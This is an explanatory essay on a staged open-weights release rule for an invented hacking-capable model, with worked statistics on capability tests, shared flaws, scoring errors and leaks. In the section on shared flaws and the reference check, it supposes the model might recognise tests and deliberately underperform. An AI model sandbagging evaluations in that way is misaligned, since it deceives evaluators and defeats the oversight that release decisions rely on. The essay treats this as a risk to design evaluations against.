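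State laws are likely to have the least effect on developers outside the United States, including the Chinese companies that published some of the most capable open weights of 2026. Some of these developers may fall below the revenue threshold, and a state would struggle to fine a company with no staff or assets in the country. Anthropic recommends that countries harmonise their rules, including their standards of evidence, to avoid a race to the bottom. Until they do, the strongest pressure on a foreign developer may come from the businesses that distribute its models. A model-sharing site or cloud company could ask for a dated release rule and the adjudicator's verdict before agreeing to host the weights.

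## A complete rule worked through with numbers

The example rule below is for Heron, an invented model with some hacking ability. Its developer hopes to publish the weights in the last of three stages and writes the whole rule before the first stage begins.

| Element | What the rule says |
|---|---|
| Stage 1 | 40 vetted security testers use Heron on the developer's servers for 60 days |
| Stage 2 | 10 vetted institutions hold the weights for 90 days |
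| Stage 3 | Anyone can download the weights |
| First test, during stage 1 | Laboratory A fine-tunes a copy of the final weights for hacking and lets it work alone on 30 newly built company networks, once each |
| Second test, during stage 2 | Laboratory B does its own fine-tuning, then gives the model to 30 computer-support workers with no hacking experience, each of whom attacks a different network of Laboratory B's design |
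| Success | Control of the network's main server within eight hours, by any route that could exist on a real network |
| Threshold | 0 to 2 successes: proceed. 3 or more: halt |
| Reference check | Each laboratory first runs its test on a model that can already do the task. Fewer than 3 successes void the test, and the release holds until the laboratory repairs it |
| Other observations | A confirmed serious attack using Heron halts the release; an absence of reports counts for nothing. Stage 3 also waits until maintainers have repaired 80% of the serious flaws that testers reported in the first 30 days |
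| Adjudicator | A panel of three, chosen by the developer, a government institute and a group of hospitals and software maintainers. Two votes decide. The panel has a veto, and publishes the score, its verdict and the weights' hash seven days before the next stage |
| Disputed attempts | Two people score each attempt without knowing the running total. If they disagree, the panel decides within 10 days, also without knowing the total. An attempt still in dispute after that counts as a success. The laboratory can't replace it |
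| Default | Hold if any result or verdict is missing |
| Developer's discretion | The developer can turn a proceed into a hold or halt, never the reverse |
| Amendments | The developer publishes every change with its reasons. Stricter limits apply at once, looser ones only to the next model |
| Leak | The release holds and the developer warns likely targets within a day. Laboratory B finishes its test. Within 30 days, the panel may raise the second test's limit from 2 successes to 3, but no further |
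| Rival release | The panel may lift a halt at the second test if a rival's public weights score at least as high as Heron there, and again in 30 new attempts, provided Heron scored below 9 |
| After a halt | A retrained version starts again at stage 1, and the panel publishes the scores of all earlier versions |

The two tests have the same limit because the first download by an institution is already irreversible.

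*Located but Not Releasable* (2026) kept to an amendment clause this strict. The researchers archived a hash of their criteria before taking any measurements, wrote down in advance what they would claim after each outcome, and allowed changes only before collecting the data they affected. All three first-stage tests failed, and the researchers followed the plans they had written for failure. But they had less to lose from a failed experiment than a developer has from a cancelled release.

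### How often a model passes one test

Suppose Heron has the same chance p of succeeding at every attempt, and no attempt affects another. The probability of exactly k successes in 30 attempts is the number of ways to choose k attempts from 30, multiplied by pᵏ(1 − p)³⁰⁻ᵏ. The chance of passing is the sum of the probabilities of 0, 1 and 2 successes. The developer treats a success rate of 3% as safe and 20% as dangerous.

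Safe: 0.97³⁰ + 30 × 0.03 × 0.97²⁹ + 435 × 0.03² × 0.97²⁸ = 0.401 + 0.372 + 0.167 = 94%

Dangerous: 0.8³⁰ + 30 × 0.2 × 0.8²⁹ + 435 × 0.2² × 0.8²⁸ = 0.001 + 0.009 + 0.034 = 4.4%

A safe model is therefore about 21 times as likely to pass as a dangerous one, so a pass is much stronger evidence than the results from a group of three patients under the 3+3 rule.

Manufacturers use the same calculation to decide whether to accept a batch of goods. NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve* explains that the inspector picks an acceptable defect rate and an unacceptable one, sets a maximum chance of error for each, and searches for a sample size and cut-off that satisfy both limits. Cancer researchers set similar limits for side effects. *Evidence-to-Decision (E2D)* (2026) gives an illustrative trial in which serious side effects are acceptable in 20% of patients and unacceptable in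 40%, and a drug with the unacceptable rate may have at most a 10% chance of passing the safety checks.

The "OC curve" (operating characteristic curve) in NIST's title shows how often a batch passes at each true defect rate. The table gives the equivalent for Heron.

| True success rate | Passes one test | Passes both, if they are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.7% | 99.3% |
| 3% | 94% | 88% |
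| 5% | 81% | 66% |
| 10% | 41% | 17% |
| 15% | 15% | 2.3% |
| 20% | 4.4% | 0.2% |

With only 30 attempts, the developer needs these exact calculations. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against the usual normal approximation when an evaluation has fewer than a few hundred data points. If Heron failed all 30 attempts, that approximation would give a margin of error of zero, wrongly implying that the model could never do the task. The exact 95% upper bound on its success rate is 9.5%. After two successes the bound is 19.5%, so two is the highest number of successes the limit can allow while ruling out a 20% success rate with 95% confidence.

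### When both tests share a flaw

If the two tests are independent, a safe model passes both 88% of the time (0.94²) and a dangerous one 0.2% of the time (0.044²). The likelihood ratio is about 450. Someone who thought Heron was 20% likely to be dangerous would lower that to about 0.06% if it passed both tests.

But the same problem could affect both tests. Heron might detect that it is being tested and perform below its ability, or both laboratories might give it poor tools. Poor tools can greatly affect the results. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites work by METR in which changing how testers drew out a model's ability had a much larger effect than changing the model version.

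Suppose there is a 30% chance that both tests share a flaw that makes a dangerous model perform like a safe one. A dangerous model then passes both tests with probability

0.3 × 0.88 + 0.7 × 0.002 ≈ 27%

and the likelihood ratio falls from about 450 to 3.3. The first test alone, with the same 30% chance of a flaw, would have given a ratio of 3.0, so the second adds almost nothing.

More attempts could not raise the ratio above 1/0.3, or about 3.3. Even if each laboratory made 300 attempts and luck no longer mattered, a dangerous model would still pass whenever the flaw was present.

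Engineers who assess safety-critical software have the same problem. *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2004) considers protection software that has handled 4,603 test demands without failing. If the test demands represent real ones, this gives 99% confidence that the software fails less than once in 1,000 demands. If the engineers are only 99% sure that the test demands are representative, their doubt about the claim roughly doubles, from 1% to 2%. Further successful demands can remove the original 1% of doubt, but not the 1% added by uncertainty about whether the test demands are representative.

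In another of Bloomfield and Littlewood's examples, a statistical test gives 81% confidence after allowing for doubt about its assumptions. A second test with the same weakness leaves confidence at 81%, but a mathematical proof with separate weaknesses raises it to 98.1%. The figures are invented, and the calculation treats the weaknesses of the test and the proof as independent. Littlewood and Wright later used a more detailed model in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (2007). They found that adding a different second line of evidence could cut doubt to a third of its earlier level, but also that a second line that fully supported the claim could sometimes reduce overall confidence. They took no position on whether this happens in practice.

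#### What different methods add

For this reason, Heron's rule uses two different methods. Laboratory A measures what the model can do alone, and Laboratory B measures what an unskilled person can do with its help. For example, if Heron is bad at planning a long attack by itself, a human partner may supply the plan. The table assumes that each test has a 30% chance of a flaw and that, before testing, Heron had a 20% chance of being dangerous.

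| Design | Dangerous models that pass both tests | Likelihood ratio | Probability of danger after two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same method, 30 attempts each | 27% | 3.3 | 7% |
| Same method, 300 attempts each | 30% | 3.3 | 7% |
| Different methods, both flawed 15% of the time | 15% | 6 | 4% |
| Different methods, flaws independent | 10% | 9 | 2.7% |

The second row has the highest pass rate because more attempts make a flawed test more likely to pass both safe models and dangerous models that look safe.

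*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) makes the same argument about safeguards. If ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all ten would fail only one time in ten billion. If their failures always coincided, all ten would fail 10% of the time, and the other nine would add no protection beyond the first.

Real methods probably fall somewhere in between. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, had AI coding agents write programs to one specification, using 23 models and three programming languages. They ran the 48 programs that passed an initial screen on a million test inputs. Two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 times if failures had been independent, and many of these joint failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.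 Variety still helped, since a single program failed 387 times on average, while groups of three that decided by majority vote failed 131 times.

Two laboratories working from the same test description could repeat each other's mistakes, so Heron's rule has Laboratory B design its own networks. The rule also uses human scorers. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) notes that AI judges favour models that resemble them, and that different models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable.

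#### Checking the test on a dangerous model

Two passes leave a 2.7% probability of danger, even if the tests use different methods and their flaws are independent. That is too high for a developer whose estimates of gains and losses give a threshold of 1%. To get below 1%, the chance of a flaw has to be under about 16% in each test. If both tests used the same method, the chance of a shared flaw would have to be under 4%.

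The reference check is meant to reduce the chance of a flaw in the test. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, recommends running a test on a model known to have the capability, because a model's failure is weak evidence that it lacks the capability unless the test can detect success. Such a check would probably have caught the problem with Japan's first run of GLM-5.3, in which the model never submitted most of its answers.

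If the check catches two-thirds of flaws, a test that passes it has a 12.5% chance of being flawed, down from 30%. Two passes by different methods with independent flaws then have a likelihood ratio of about 36 and leave a 0.7% probability of danger. The two-thirds is a guess, and the check can't catch every flaw. For example, if Heron recognises tests and the reference model doesn't, the reference model will score well but the test will still be misleading.

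### Two successes and a disputed third

Suppose Laboratory A records two clear successes. In another attempt, Heron takes over the network with an administrator's password that an engineer accidentally left in a file while building the network. One scorer counts the attempt as a success because people leave passwords in files on real networks too. The other rejects it because the laboratory never meant to test this.

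| Successes in 30 attempts | Likelihood ratio | Probability of danger, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 324 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 40 | 0.6% |
| 2 | 5 | 5% |
| 3 | 0.6 | 29% |

The rule requires a hold of up to ten days while the panel decides. If the panel accepts the attempt, or can't decide, the release halts. If the panel rejects it, Heron proceeds to stage 2. The laboratory can't run a new attempt instead, because even a dangerous model would fail it 80% of the time.

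The panel still has to judge whether this route could exist on a real network. That possibility would be hard to deny, so the first scorer has the stronger argument.

 

The table also shows that a bare pass, with exactly two successes, is weaker evidence than the average pass. A developer that sees this result can use its discretion to hold the release and specify a further test.

Scoring errors can affect the result even when nobody notices a dispute. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) gives the success rate measured by an imperfect judge as the judge's false-positive rate plus the true success rate multiplied by the difference between the judge's true-positive and false-positive rates. Suppose the scorers recognise 90% of real successes and wrongly accept 2% of failures. A safe model then appears to succeed 4.6% of the time, and its chance of passing falls from 94% to 84%. A dangerous model's chance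 of passing rises only from 4.4% to 4.9%. Because failures greatly outnumber successes in this test, wrongly accepting a small share of failures distorts the result more than missing a small share of successes.

### A leak during the second stage

On day 30 of stage 2, someone posts Heron's weights on a file-sharing site. A similar leak happened in 2023, when Meta meant to give LLaMA only to approved researchers but the full model appeared online within days, according to *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2023).

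The rule requires a hold, and the developer warns hospitals and other likely targets within a day. The panel compares the leaked files with the hash it published before stage 2 to check whether they are the version Laboratory A tested. After Laboratory B finishes its test, the panel has until day 60 to decide whether to raise the limit from 2 successes to 3.

With the higher limit, a safe model would pass the second test 99% of the time and a dangerous one 12%, up from 4.4%. Whether that increase is acceptable depends on how much of the possible harm the leak has already caused. The panel has to estimate that share from poor evidence, and one download by a criminal group may matter more than a thousand by hobbyists.

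### A rival's equal model in the last week

Five days before stage 2 ends, another company publishes the weights of a model that seems as capable as Heron. Models from different companies can be this closely matched. For example, when Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August 2026, the model was tied with Kimi K3 as the top open model on a general intelligence index, according to the news report *GLM-5.3*.

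If Heron has two or fewer successes in Laboratory B's test, the release continues on schedule regardless of the rival model. If Heron has five, the release halts, and the developer can ask the panel to apply the rival clause. Laboratory B then fine-tunes the rival model with the same budget and tests it twice. This can't be done properly in five days, so the halt lasts past the planned release date.

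A rival with a true success rate of 10% would score 5 or more about 18% of the time, but would do so twice only 3% of the time. The clause is therefore hard to satisfy by luck, but it would also often reject a true claim. A rival whose true rate is 5 in 30, the same as Heron's score, would meet the condition twice only about a third of the time.

The panel still has to judge whether two models that are equal at this task are equally dangerous in other ways. The tie on the general index would not settle that, because GLM-5.3 did better than Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, although different testers ran the two evaluations.

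### Where the rule is weakest

#### The choice of 3% and 20%

The developer chose these rates, and a success rate of 3% is safe only if attackers can't try very often. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, the formula used in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025). At 3%, someone who tries 100 times has a 95% chance of succeeding. An attacker needs 33 attempts on average at 3% and 5 at 20%, so the "safe" rate requires roughly seven times as many attempts as the "dangerous" one, which will matter little to an attacker who can practise in private.

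Jones, Tong and colleagues (*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, 2025) warn that a model can behave safely in a small test and still reveal dangerous information across billions of requests. Their method looks at the test requests most likely to produce the behaviour, and forecasts what will happen when the model receives up to a thousand times as many requests as were tested. A developer could use such forecasts to check whether 3% is low enough.

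The rule also gives little information about models whose success rates fall between the two rates. A model that succeeds 10% of the time passes both tests 17% of the time, even if neither test has a flaw. If the developer decided that 10% was dangerous, it could get similar error rates with about 130 attempts per test and a limit of 7, which is more than four times the work. This approach becomes impractical for much rarer harms. Kaur calculates that it takes about 46,000 trials without a harmful result to get ten-to-one evidence favoring a harm rate of 1 in 20,000 over 1 in 10,000.

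#### Attempts that are not independent

Thirty attempts provide less evidence if they resemble one another. Suppose Laboratory A builds only six networks and has Heron attack each five times, and Heron either succeeds in all five attempts on a network or fails in all five. Heron then passes only if all six networks resist it. A dangerous model that can gain control of 20% of networks passes 26% of the time (0.8⁶), compared with 4.4% for 30 independent attempts. A safe model passes 83% of the time, so the likelihood ratio falls from 21 to about 3.

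Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that accounting for related questions tripled the margin of error on one reading test. To reduce this problem, Heron's rule requires 30 different networks, but one team builds all the networks for each test and may leave the same weakness in many of them.

The laboratory also has to define what counts as one attempt. Kaur points out that an expert who tries a hundred approaches, each based on the results of the last, has run only one trial. In Heron's rule, everything the model does on one network in eight hours is one attempt.

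#### A task that stands in for real harm

Both tests measure attacks on laboratory-built networks. These networks may lack security staff who would notice an intruder, which would make Heron look more dangerous than it is. They may also lack the old and badly configured equipment that many hospitals use, and the tests would then understate the danger. Kaur shows that a test with no harmful results doesn't establish an upper limit on harm in real use unless there is some reason to think the test resembles real use.

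The tests also cover only hacking, so a developer with reason to worry about biology would need a second pair of tests with its own limits. If Heron took over 3% of the laboratories' networks but 20% of real ones, the developer would publish it 88% of the time, even with everyone following the rule exactly.
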